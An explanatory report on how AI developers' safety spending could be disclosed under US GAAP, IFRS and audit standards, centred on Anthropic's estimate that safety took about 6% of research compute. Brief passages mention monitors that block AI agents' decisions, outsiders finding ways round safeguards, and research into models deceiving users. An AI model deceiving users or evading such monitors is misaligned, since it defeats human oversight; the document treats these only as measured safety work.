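# Disclosing AI safety costs through financial reporting and assurance standards

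## How companies report costs and what counts as an AI safety cost

Companies that develop advanced AI spend money on making their systems less likely to cause harm. They employ safety researchers, run experiments on costly chips, test models before release and monitor how customers use them afterwards. Developers say this work is expensive, but outsiders can seldom tell how much a company spent on it in a given year, or on what.

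Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and they measure it in chip-hours or money. An accountant would apply a stricter standard and ask for an amount that covers a stated period, follows written rules and has been tested by someone independent.

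Company accounts already meet that standard for revenue, pay and tax. Whether they could meet it for safety depends on how company reports work and what counts as a safety cost. A safety cost is money, staff time or computing power that a developer uses to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. A safety-spending line is a stated amount of safety cost for a period, reported in the accounts, in a note to them or in a separate schedule.

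### The parts of a company's report

Most US public companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains the form item by item. The company describes its business and main risks, management discusses the year's results, and the audited financial statements follow.

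The income statement is the most important financial statement for understanding a company's spending. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares it to a set of stairs, with revenue at the top. The company first subtracts the cost of producing what it sold, which leaves gross profit. It then subtracts operating expenses, such as administrative salaries, marketing and research into new products, followed by interest and tax. The result is the net profit or loss. Because the statement has few lines, a company includes most particular costs, including safety research, in broader categories.

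In the notes to its financial statements, a company explains its accounting policies and breaks totals into parts. A developer could report its safety costs in a note without adding a line to the income statement.

In management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, managers explain in their own words the company's results and the trends and uncertainties that could materially affect them. They may also describe what the company is doing about its risks. The separate list of risk factors is less useful for learning how a company handles its risks because, as the SEC observes, companies in practice use it only to describe them.

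Other material appears outside the annual report, in sustainability reports, public benefit reports and blog posts. One example is Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 6% estimate. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor the measurements in that post, so voluntary figures can be checked, but the company decides what it publishes and what access the evaluators get. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) faced a milder form of this problem with the profit measures that many companies define themselves and publish. In explaining its new standard, *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024), the IASB noted that companies typically report such measures outside the financial statements, often without assurance, and that investors struggle to find out how companies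 calculate them.

### What the auditor's opinion covers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Under *AS 3101*, the auditor gives an opinion that the financial statements, "including the related notes and any related schedule(s)", present the company's financial position and results fairly, "in all material respects", under the applicable accounting rules. To reach that opinion, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, by testing samples of evidence and evaluating management's significant estimates.

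A safety amount in a note to the financial statements would fall under the auditor's opinion. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the auditor judges the statements as a whole, and an error that is large relative to the safety amount may be trivial for the accounts. Even when auditors single out an especially difficult matter in their report, they must state that they are not giving a separate opinion on it.

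The auditor has a much lighter duty for the rest of the annual report, including management's discussion and analysis (MD&A). Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), the auditor should read this other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but does not have to corroborate it. If there is a material inconsistency and the financial statements are correct, the auditor asks the company to revise the other information. If the company refuses, the auditor may add an explanatory paragraph to the audit report or withdraw from the engagement.

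Suppose a developer's managers write in the MD&A that the company spent $400 million on safety research. If the income statement shows $300 million for all research, the auditor will object. If it shows $3 billion, the two figures are consistent, and the auditor can let the $400 million stand without asking where it came from. The auditor would not make even this comparison for a blog post with the same number, because the post is not part of a document that contains the audited statements.

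The law provides other safeguards besides auditors. It forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements, and it requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the annual report. The SEC does not vouch for the report's accuracy, but its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years.

### Accounting rules and materiality

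Companies use two main sets of accounting rules. US companies follow US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes. Companies in most other countries follow IFRS (International Financial Reporting Standards), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. IFRS 18, the IASB's new standard on the layout of accounts, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and the EU adopted it in February 2026 (XBRL International, *EU officially adopts IFRS 18*, 2026).

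Neither set has a category for AI safety, so whether a developer must show the cost depends on general tests, above all materiality. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could change a reasonable investor's decision. In a bulletin printed in the Federal Register (1999), the SEC's staff told companies and auditors that they may not rely on a percentage threshold alone, such as the customary 5%, and must also weigh the circumstances. Under that guidance, a developer with $20 billion of yearly expenses and $150 million of safety costs could not treat the safety costs as immaterial just because they are under 1% of the total. An investor who bought shares because the developer had a reputation for caution might care about that $150 million, particularly if it had halved since the year before.

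In practice, however, the IASB heard that some companies treat the disclosure rules as a checklist, partly because auditors and regulators are then less likely to challenge their judgement. AI safety is not an item on any such checklist. The materiality test is also based only on what matters to investors, so even good reasons a member of the public has for wanting the figure don't count unless investors share them. The EU's sustainability rules use a broader test, double materiality, which also counts a company's effects on people and the environment.

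### Function and nature

Companies can classify expenses by function or by nature. Function is what the expense is for, such as research or sales. Nature is the type of expense, such as pay, rent, electricity, or depreciation (the yearly share of the price of long-lived equipment). A safety researcher's salary is a research cost by function and an employee cost by nature. The nature of a compute cost depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent capacity from cloud companies. These developers record a rental charge, while a developer with its own chips records depreciation and electricity.

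Safety is a purpose, so only classifying expenses by function can isolate its cost. The newest US rule is therefore of limited help. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* describes a required note in which public companies break captions such as research and development into employee compensation, depreciation and other natural expenses. The note will show how much research spending went to salaries, but not how much of that went to safety researchers.

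IFRS 18 gives companies more choice. A company must present its operating expenses by function, by nature or by a mixture of the two, whichever gives the most useful structured summary. If allocating an expense to functions would be so arbitrary that the resulting lines would misrepresent those functions, the company must classify that expense by nature. The IFRS Foundation's *Initial consideration* (2026), a staff paper for the committee that interprets the standards, concludes that a company may even split one kind of expense between the two methods if its labels make clear what each line includes. On that reading, a developer could put the pay of its full-time safety staff in a function line and leave shared computing costs in a line by nature. The safety line would be accurate but incomplete, because it would exclude the shared computing used for safety work.

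### Kinds of safety cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), roughly outlines what safety work involves. He writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of this creates identifiable costs for the developer.

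| Kind of safety cost | What the developer pays for | Nature of the expense |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | Staff who study how models behave and how to control them | Salaries, bonuses, shares |
| Compute for safety experiments | Chip time to train and probe models for research | Cloud rental, or depreciation and power |
| Testing before release | Attempts to make a model misbehave, by staff or by paid outsiders | Pay, compute, rewards |
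| Outside evaluators | Independent review of a model or of the company's own risk assessment | Fees, and the time of staff who assist |
| Filters on customer traffic | Programs that screen requests and answers for misuse | Compute |
| Security | Protection of models and systems against theft and intrusion | Pay, software, equipment |
| Governance staff | People who write safety policies and deal with boards and regulators | Pay |

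Misuse filters are easy to miss when counting safety costs because they run alongside the product, outside the research department. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes public reports on compute, with companies logging every job their chips do. Its sample log labels research and development separately from monitoring, and lists a program that detects misuse under monitoring. A developer that reported only its safety research would leave that program out, even though its cost grows with every new customer.

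Some safety work is done by a company's own staff and produces no invoice. METR, an independent evaluator, examined part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Its reviewers used a version of the report containing five passages that were left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. People at Anthropic spent hours supplying that material, and payroll records will not show those hours as safety work unless someone logged them.

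A cost can also change its nature while its purpose stays the same. Anthropic pays rewards to outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. In October 2026, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for the same job, meant to match the hundreds of participants in the rewards programme. A developer that switched from rewards to automated testing would pay outsiders less and spend more on compute. Someone who followed only the payments to outsiders would wrongly conclude that the developer was testing less.

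### Joint costs

Security spending protects both the public from stolen models and the developer's trade secrets. A cost that serves two purposes is a joint cost, and the largest in AI are training runs that make a model both safer and more useful.

A developer might spend $50 million on a training run that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably and to refuse dangerous requests. It could count all $50 million as a safety cost, or half of it, or only the $5 million that the safety goals added. A sensible accountant could defend any of these figures, though the highest is ten times the lowest. Without a written rule, readers cannot know which method the developer used, or whether it used the same one last year.

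Careful definitions reduce the room for judgment about what counts as a safety cost, but they don't eliminate it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate work that makes models more capable from other work, so that governments or companies could limit the former. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, so they preferred to count too much as capability work, partly because they expected companies to relabel activities to escape a limit. A developer that publishes a safety figure has a similar incentive to relabel work, since every doubtful item it counts as safety makes it look more responsible.

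### Lost revenue and opportunity cost

Unlike the items in the table, holding back a model has a cost that accounts never record. If a developer delays a release by three months to finish its tests, it pays the testers' wages, which appear in the accounts, and gives up three months of sales. Economists call the value of a forgone alternative an opportunity cost. Accounts leave it out because they are built from transactions, and a sale that did not happen is not a transaction. If the tests cost $5 million and the lost sales would have come to $300 million, the accounts show an expense of $5 million.

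Compute also has an opportunity cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Using more chips for safety leaves fewer for capability research or customers, and Gan measures this opportunity cost by the services that customers lose. The developer's books would show only what it pays to rent or run the chips, which is the same whatever they are used for.

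Accountants have good reason to leave out the revenue a developer loses by delaying a model, because nobody can observe what the model would have earned. Some customers would have waited and others would have gone to a competitor, and a developer that wanted to look careful could choose a high forecast of the lost revenue. Managers can still describe a delay in the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where they explain what affected the company's results. But a safety-spending line can include only costs the company incurred, so a developer that shelved its most profitable model could report a smaller figure than a rival that released everything and hired a large safety team.

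### Four questions for any safety figure

Four questions help a reader judge how far to trust a figure for safety spending.

1. Who must report it? A developer that volunteers a number can stop in the year when the number looks bad.
2. What defines the figure? The definition has to say which kinds of cost are in, how the developer divides joint costs, and what period and which parts of the company the amount covers.
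3. Who checks it? An auditor may have tested the amount, or merely read it for consistency, or never have seen it.
4. What happens if it is wrong? The answer may be a correction on a website, an objection from the auditor, or legal liability for the company and the officers who signed.

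## Anthropic's estimate that safety work took 6% of its research compute

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of how it develops AI, including an estimate that safety research had taken about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. No accounting standard or listing rule required it to do so. A few days earlier Dario Amodei had urged leading developers to slow down together, and the company wanted outsiders to be able to follow the pace of development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes its aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

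Anthropic did not present the estimate as a measure of what safety costs, so anyone who wants to use it that way has to work out what it includes.

### How Anthropic measured the share

Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", a phrase Wheatley also quotes. The software that assigns jobs to chips can log every job, whereas few researchers keep timesheets.

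The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes chips that serve customers. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it left out two things. These were work that improves a model's abilities and its safety together, and the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse.

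Anthropic left out doubtful items, which lowered its estimate. The definition that Westover and Sheffield prefer also leans toward exclusion. But readers need to know how much work the company excluded. If joint work took another 10% of research compute, Anthropic could count half of it next year and report 11% without changing how it allocates compute.

An example disclosure by Dean and Larsen shows how much the reported safety share depends on which compute is counted. Their hypothetical developer uses 64% of all its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, the developer can report a safety share of 4% of total compute or 6% of research compute. If it also counts the classifiers as both safety work and research compute, the second figure rises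 to 11%. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary on a Korean developer forum, mixes up total and research compute, describing the measurement as a share of all compute and then giving the 6% as a share of research compute.

Park's summary also lists two requirements for an outside check: published definitions of the categories and a fresh run of the classifier on a random sample of the workloads. This classifier sorts computing jobs and is separate from the programs that screen for misuse, so software did at least part of the sorting. Small errors matter a great deal because safety is a small category. If the software correctly labelled all the safety work but also labelled 2% of everything else as safety, a true share of about 4% would come out as 6%.

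Accounts of the post also disagree about what a second figure in it, 12%, measures. IT之家 and Park both report that safety took about 12% of the compute in AI-led research, meaning research in which Anthropic's model Claude does most of the work. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-led research, whether or not it concerned safety, took 12% of all research compute. If the first reading is right, safety's share of compute was about twice as high in AI-led research as in research overall. The EconoTimes reading fits one of the policies that Anthropic discussed, a limit on the compute available to AI research agents. In audited financial statements, a label and a note would normally make clear what such a figure measures.

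Anthropic published the compute estimate beside two other measurements, which IT之家 and Park describe in more detail.

| Measurement | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research Claude leads | August 2026 | About 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February; none of it fully autonomous |
| How well Anthropic oversees its AI agents | August 2026 | Monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions; people reviewed about 50 transcripts a week |
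| How much research compute goes to safety | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% |

For the first measurement, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. One instance of Claude then studied how staff did the work, while another graded how automated it was. Anthropic also gave an earlier value for this measurement, so readers can see how it changed, but the safety share has no earlier value for comparison.

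### What the percentage omits as a cost

Anthropic warned against treating the 6% figure as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. If 15% of a developer's researchers worked on safety and received 6% of its research compute, both figures would be accurate but would give very different impressions of its safety effort.

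The largest omission for this kind of work is researchers' pay, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts may use very little compute. The estimate also omits payments to outsiders and the salaries of governance staff. Anthropic excluded the misuse filters in its products, along with other classifiers, although the filters use compute, perhaps a lot of it.

Anthropic also published the percentage without a dollar figure. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the July week. Converting the 6% to dollars requires guessing how much of that spending went to research. Gan models a developer that starts with 55% of its compute in capability and safety research combined.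 On that assumption, safety research would have cost Anthropic about $330 million in the quarter. Gan also cites a frontier developer whose accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic spent 73% the same way, and all of it went to research, safety research would have cost about $440 million.

Both calculations extrapolate from one week to three months and assume that every chip-hour costs the same, which is not true. If safety researchers used 6% of the chip-hours but worked on older chips at half the price, their share of the cost would be about 3%. Dean and Larsen want companies to convert hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the conversion ratios, which would at least let readers see the problem.

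### What one week can show

Anthropic estimated that safety research, narrowly defined, took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July. The estimate shows that Anthropic can sort its workloads by purpose, so the company would find it hard to argue later that nobody can produce such a figure.

But a week is less than 2% of a year, and developers do not use compute evenly. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", in a filing that Gan quotes, and moves it among research, customers and internal use. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for research, including 6,000 for safety. If a large training run ends and 50,000 chips move to serving customers, the safety share doubles to 12% even though the safety team has no more chips than before. In the weeks before a release, the share might rise because of extra testing, or fall because the last stages of training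 need every available chip. Readers cannot tell from one observation whether a developer's priorities have changed or its compute use has simply fluctuated as usual.

The period runs from 13 to 20 July, both Mondays, so it is seven or eight days long, depending on whether the last day counts. The difference hardly affects a rounded percentage, but an auditor would ask about it, because the compute for a job that starts in one period and ends in the next has to be assigned to one of them or split between them.

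The choice of week matters more. Anthropic published about two months after the window closed and could have used a later week, or several. There is no sign that it picked a flattering week, and 6% is not obviously flattering, but outsiders still have to trust that it didn't. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that covers all of the previous two weeks, so that a company could not choose which week to report.

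The estimate could still serve as a baseline. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, and the July week came before Amodei publicly called for this. A later figure using the same definition would give some evidence of whether the company had moved compute towards safety.

### Obligation, checking and consequences

Anthropic has answered the question about definition more fully than the other three questions for a safety figure. No one requires it to report. According to IT之家, the company hopes to continue publishing such data, a weaker commitment than the one it made to publish its Public Benefit Report every year. IT之家 also describes the three measurements as prototypes, so the method may change even if publication continues.

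Anthropic is relying on independent evaluators to check its measurements. It plans to bring them in from several organisations to work inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would also verify safety practices and report incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation.

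This arrangement could work well for compute. Suppose an evaluator drew 1,000 chip-hours at random from the July logs, read what each job was for and judged 60 of the hours to be safety research. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 4.5% to 7.5%. A few people could do this in weeks. They would have to judge the jobs themselves, because running Anthropic's classifier again would only repeat its mistakes. They would also need evidence that the logs were complete and included any computing other companies did on Anthropic's behalf.

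As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a verification of the 6% estimate. Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements, but critiquing the method did not test the resulting figure. The evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

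If the figure were wrong, the most likely consequences would be a correction and some embarrassment, because neither the audit nor the officers' certification covers a blog post. Dean and Larsen argue that developers should disclose compute figures through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They would begin with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move the numbers into financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect that a chief executive and board facing real liability would have the figures checked internally before signing.

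### Comparable figures

The best-known earlier number came from OpenAI, which pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge covered future use of a fixed amount of compute, so it cannot be compared with a measured share of one week's research compute in 2026.

Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far lower, but it covers only research compute, while a budget also includes pay, and ethical use is a wider category than safety research. A developer with many safety staff and modest experiments could be spending much closer to a third of its budget on safety than its compute share suggests.

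### Whether an unaudited figure is worth publishing

One argument for publishing estimates like Anthropic's is that they can appear quickly. Anthropic's came out within two months of the week it describes, while an audited annual figure for 2026 could not appear before 2027. A company's compute spending can grow fourfold in a year, as Josh You calculates for Anthropic, so an annual figure would be out of date by the time it was published.

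Publishing the estimate also sets a useful precedent. Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, and a rival that declines now has to explain why. Dean and Larsen make a related point about verified disclosures, arguing that governments can write workable rules more quickly for a process that companies have already built and tested. Publication could also allow comparison over time, once there are at least two figures based on the same definition.

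However, Anthropic chose which week to measure and what to count as safety work, and it can change either or stop publishing the estimate. Caveats also tend to get lost when others repeat a figure. EconoTimes reported the 6% in October without mentioning that it excluded joint work and safety classifiers, so readers could easily have thought it covered all of Anthropic's safety work. A critic could leave out the same exclusions and present 6% as proof of neglect.

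Publishing the estimate was still better than withholding it, because Anthropic could have defined safety just as freely in private, and outsiders would have had nothing specific to question. The objections are more useful for improving the next figure. Anthropic could announce in advance which weeks it will measure, or report every week. It could also list joint work and classifiers as separate amounts beside the 6%, so that readers could add them back if they wished and would notice if work moved between categories.

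## Research and development expense rules and where safety costs appear

Anthropic chose to publish its 6% estimate, but a company that publishes accounts under US GAAP or IFRS must disclose its total research and development expense for each year. For an AI developer, that total includes most of its safety research, along with the much larger cost of making models more capable. Accounting rules determine which costs go into the total and when. From 2027, US public companies must also show what kinds of cost the total contains, though they do not have to disclose what the research was for.

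### Research costs under US GAAP

The US rules on research costs, known as ASC 730, date from 1974 and have changed little since. The accounting firm KPMG reprints them with commentary in its handbook *Research and development* (2025). Research is a planned search for new knowledge that a company hopes will help it create or significantly improve a product, service or process. Development turns research findings or other knowledge into a plan or design for something new or significantly better, and includes building and testing prototypes.

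A company must expense nearly all research and development costs when it incurs them, rather than spread them over the years in which the product sells. The main exception is equipment and purchased intangible assets that have another use after the current project. For example, a developer that buys chips for one experiment can use them for the next, so it records them as an asset and charges depreciation to research expense while researchers use them.

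Research expense also includes the pay of research staff, fees to outside contractors and a reasonable share of indirect costs, but not general administration that has no clear link to research. The pay of a scientist who studies how models behave is therefore a research expense, while the pay of a colleague who writes policy papers for the board probably is not. If a developer hires an outside evaluator to test an unreleased model, the fee is a research cost. The developer must record it as the evaluator does the work, even if the bill arrives the following year.

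Testing is harder to classify because its treatment depends on when it happens. Testing preproduction prototypes and models counts as research and development, but routine testing during commercial production, trouble-shooting and routine efforts to improve an existing product do not. The rules were not written with AI in mind, but the natural reading is that trying to make a model misbehave before release is a research cost, while running the same test every month on a model that customers already use is an operating cost.

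KPMG makes a similar distinction for medicines. The work needed to win a regulator's approval is generally research and development, but ongoing compliance work after approval may belong with selling and administrative costs. Later work that would lead to a further approval counts as research and development again. KPMG warns that work before and after approval can look alike, so companies need significant judgment to classify it.

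An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would face this problem constantly. Suppose it spends $20 million a year attacking its released models and uses the results to train their successors. It could report this as research, because the work contributes to a new product, or as cost of revenue, because the work protects customers of the current one. The choice would change its research total by $20 million for the same work.

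A company has to disclose in the notes to its accounts only the total research and development cost it expensed in each period. The research expense in Anthropic's prospectus is one such total.

US public companies must also discuss significant changes in research expense in the MD&A. According to KPMG, the SEC expects them to break this discussion down, and its staff commonly ask for figures by product or programme, by internal and external spending, or by type of expense. A breakdown by programme could show safety research separately if the developer ran it as a programme, but a developer whose safety staff were spread across its product teams would have no such programme to report. The auditor also only reads the MD&A for consistency with the accounts.

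### Development costs under IFRS

The international rules treat research in much the same way but development differently. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), or IAS 38, defines research as original, planned work done in the hope of gaining new scientific or technical knowledge. It defines development as the use of that or other knowledge to plan or design new or much improved products, processes, systems or services before commercial production or use begins.

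Companies must expense research immediately, because at that stage they cannot demonstrate that they have an asset that will probably bring future benefits. They must capitalise development, which means recording the cost as an asset and spreading it over the asset's useful life, once they can demonstrate all six of these conditions:

1. Completing the asset, so that the company can use or sell it, is technically feasible.
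2. The company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably generate economic benefits. The company can show this by pointing to a market for the asset or its output or, for something it will use internally, to its usefulness.
5. The company has adequate technical, financial and other resources to finish the work and use or sell the result.
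6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

A company that cannot separate the research phase of a project from the development phase must treat the whole project as research. A company also cannot capitalise spending from before it met the conditions for capitalising development costs. In an example in the standard, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process during a year and meets the conditions on 1 December. It capitalises only the 100 it spent after that date, and the other 900 remains an expense.

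Most safety research would be an expense under these rules. A study of why models deceive their users produces knowledge, but the developer could rarely demonstrate that this knowledge is an asset with probable economic benefits. A program that filters misuse is more likely to qualify as an asset, since the developer can point to its usefulness within the business.

Spending on tests before release could also become part of an asset. The cost of an asset that a company develops itself includes all costs directly attributable to preparing it to operate as management intends. A developer may not know until late in training whether a model is good enough to sell, so it might meet the six conditions only in the last few weeks before release, when much of the safety testing happens. If it capitalised $100 million of testing and expected the model to last two years, it would report a $50 million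 expense each year. A US developer that ran identical tests would report the full $100 million immediately.

The same treatment applies whatever the purpose of the work. In 2009 the committee that interprets the international standards declined a request for guidance on the cost of complying with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, noting that IAS 38 already had definitions and criteria that companies could apply. In March 2025 it considered the case of a company that had promised to cut its carbon emissions and was paying for research into how to do so. It declined to start a project because it had found no material differences in how companies account for research and development. A developer that asked for special treatment of AI safety research would probably get a similar reply.

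Companies that follow IFRS must disclose the total research and development cost they expensed during the year. Like their US counterparts, they do not have to state the purpose of the work.

### Safety software as an expense or an asset

US companies can also capitalise some costs, including part of what they spend on software. Whether safety software qualifies depends on where the developer uses it. The cost of building a tool that helps researchers trace what happens inside a model is a research expense, which the developer charges immediately. If the developer builds a filter that screens customers' requests, the separate rules on software may apply, and the developer may be able to capitalise the cost.

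FASB's ASU 2025-06 changed the rules for capitalising the cost of software that companies build for their own use. The new rules take effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier, according to KPMG. Software for research and development remains an immediate expense.

Whether a developer expenses or capitalises a safety cost affects when the cost appears in its reported expenses. Suppose a developer pays its engineers $30 million to build a misuse filter. If it expenses the cost, it reports $30 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. If it capitalises the cost and expects the filter to last three years, it reports $10 million a year. Someone comparing the first-year expenses of two developers that used different methods could conclude that one spent three times as much as the other on the same filter.

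### The new breakdown of expenses

The US rule on the breakdown of expenses, mentioned earlier, is FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), also known as ASU 2024-03. It leaves the lines of the income statement as they are and requires a new table in the notes. A company prepares the disclosure in five steps:

1. It identifies each expense line that contains any of five natural categories: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and depletion or similar costs in industries such as oil, gas and mining. Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as software and patents.
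2. It splits each of these lines into the categories. A line that consists entirely of one category needs no further split.
3. It adds certain amounts that other rules already require it to disclose, such as losses on equipment that has fallen in value.
4. It puts whatever remains in "other items" and describes in words what types of expense they are.
5. It discloses its total selling expenses and, in its annual accounts, how it defines them.

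The company may use estimates that give a reasonable approximation, so it does not have to trace every transaction.

FASB illustrates the table with a service company whose research and development expense is $57,235. This consists of $46,242 for employee compensation, $1,454 for one-off payments to departing staff and $17,836 for other items, less $8,297 reimbursed by a partner. The company explains that the other items are mainly professional services and licences. The breakdown shows that most of the money went on staff, but it doesn't show what they worked on.

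An AI developer's table may be even less informative, because rented computing has no category of its own. A developer must show the cost of its operating leases, a common type of rental contract, separately if the whole cost falls within one line of the income statement. If it uses leased capacity for both research and customers, the cost falls within two lines. The developer can then include the cost in "other items" in both lines, and would describe one of its largest costs without giving an amount.

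The table can also understate the pay of people who build safety software. When a company capitalises its engineers' pay, the cost later reaches the income statement as amortisation, and FASB does not require the company to trace it back to pay. The $30 million the developer paid its engineers to build the misuse filter would never appear under employee compensation.

The standard applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and interim periods beginning after 15 December 2027. CFO Dive reported that FASB had reworded the effective date to clear up confusion, without postponing it. Some companies later called for a delay, but FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said in June 2026 that there was no delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026). Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income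 Statement Expenses*, updated on 30 September 2026, gives the same dates.

A public developer whose financial year ends in December will therefore publish its first table early in 2028, in its accounts for 2027. It does not have to apply the standard to earlier years, so readers may have to wait until 2029 to compare two years. Private companies are generally exempt, but Deloitte notes that a company in the process of going public is not.

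### An invented developer with $10 billion of expenses

A hypothetical developer has yearly expenses of $10 billion, of which $750 million are safety costs. These figures assume that it has already divided its joint costs between safety and other purposes.

| Line in the income statement | Amount reported | Safety costs within the line | Safety total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $4.0bn | Filters on customer traffic, $200m | $200m |
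| Research and development | $5.0bn | Safety researchers, $150m; safety experiments, $250m; testing before release, $100m | $500m |
| Marketing | $0.6bn | None | $0 |
| Administration | $0.4bn | Governance staff, $50m | $50m |
| Total | $10.0bn | | $750m |

The developer publishes only the first two columns, and readers could not work out the other two from them. Safety makes up 7.5% of all expenses, 10% of research spending and 12.5% of administrative spending, but the published accounts would look the same if it made up 1% of each.

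Suppose the developer applies the new US standard. Its safety experiments incur $70 million of depreciation on its own chips and $180 million in rented computing. The $100 million of testing consists of $40 million in staff pay and $60 million in rented computing and fees to outside testers. Its research and development table might look like this, except that the last column would not appear.

| Part of research expense | Amount in the table | Safety cost within it |
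|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $1,200m | $190m |
| Depreciation | $800m | $70m |
| Amortisation of intangible assets | $100m | $0 |
| Other items, mainly rented computing | $2,900m | $240m |
| Total | $5,000m | $500m |

The new table shows investors for the first time that research staff cost $1.2 billion, but not that $190 million of this went to people working on safety. If the developer dismissed a third of its safety researchers and spent the $50 million it saved on engineers who improve the model's coding, none of the published amounts would change.

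Even a complete breakdown of research expense by purpose would leave out a third of the developer's safety costs, because the $250 million spent on filters and governance staff is reported in other expense lines.

### Whether companies should disclose more about research

For years, investors have asked for more detail about expenses. They told FASB that companies combine costs that behave differently, such as pay and materials, which makes future expenses hard to predict. A similar argument applies to safety, because a research total that grows every year can hide a cut in safety research.

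FASB chose to break expenses down by type instead of purpose, partly because deciding why a company incurred a cost is subjective. An engineer's salary is employee compensation whatever the engineer does, but two companies may disagree about whether the work is research. They would disagree more often about whether it is safety research, so investors could trust a comparison of two AI developers' compensation costs more than a comparison of their safety costs.

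Yet US accounting rules already require some organisations to report expenses by purpose. Not-for-profits must show their expenses by function, including major programmes, and split each function into types such as salaries, rent and depreciation. A charity with a major programme of AI safety research would have to disclose what the programme cost and how much of that was salaries. FASB considered a similar requirement for businesses, but companies objected that their systems were not set up for it and that changing them would be prohibitively expensive.

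Selling expenses are a more promising model for a safety figure. They are also a category based on purpose, and FASB lets each company decide what counts, but the company must disclose the total and explain its definition. If it changes the definition, it must give the reason and restate the earlier periods shown for comparison, unless that is impracticable.

A rule for safety costs could work the same way. The hypothetical developer would report $750 million in a note, list what it had included and explain any change from the year before. This would make it harder to improve the figure by quietly relabelling work. Developers' figures still would not be comparable, because a rival could define safety more broadly. In two of FASB's examples for selling expenses, for example, one company's definition includes the cost of managing client relationships, while the other's mentions only advertising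 and certain costs of winning customers.

Developers don't have to wait for such a rule, because the new standard lets companies add voluntary figures inside or outside the table, provided they keep them separate from the required amounts. Some safety costs might also appear under the segment reporting rules, which require companies to disclose significant segment expenses.

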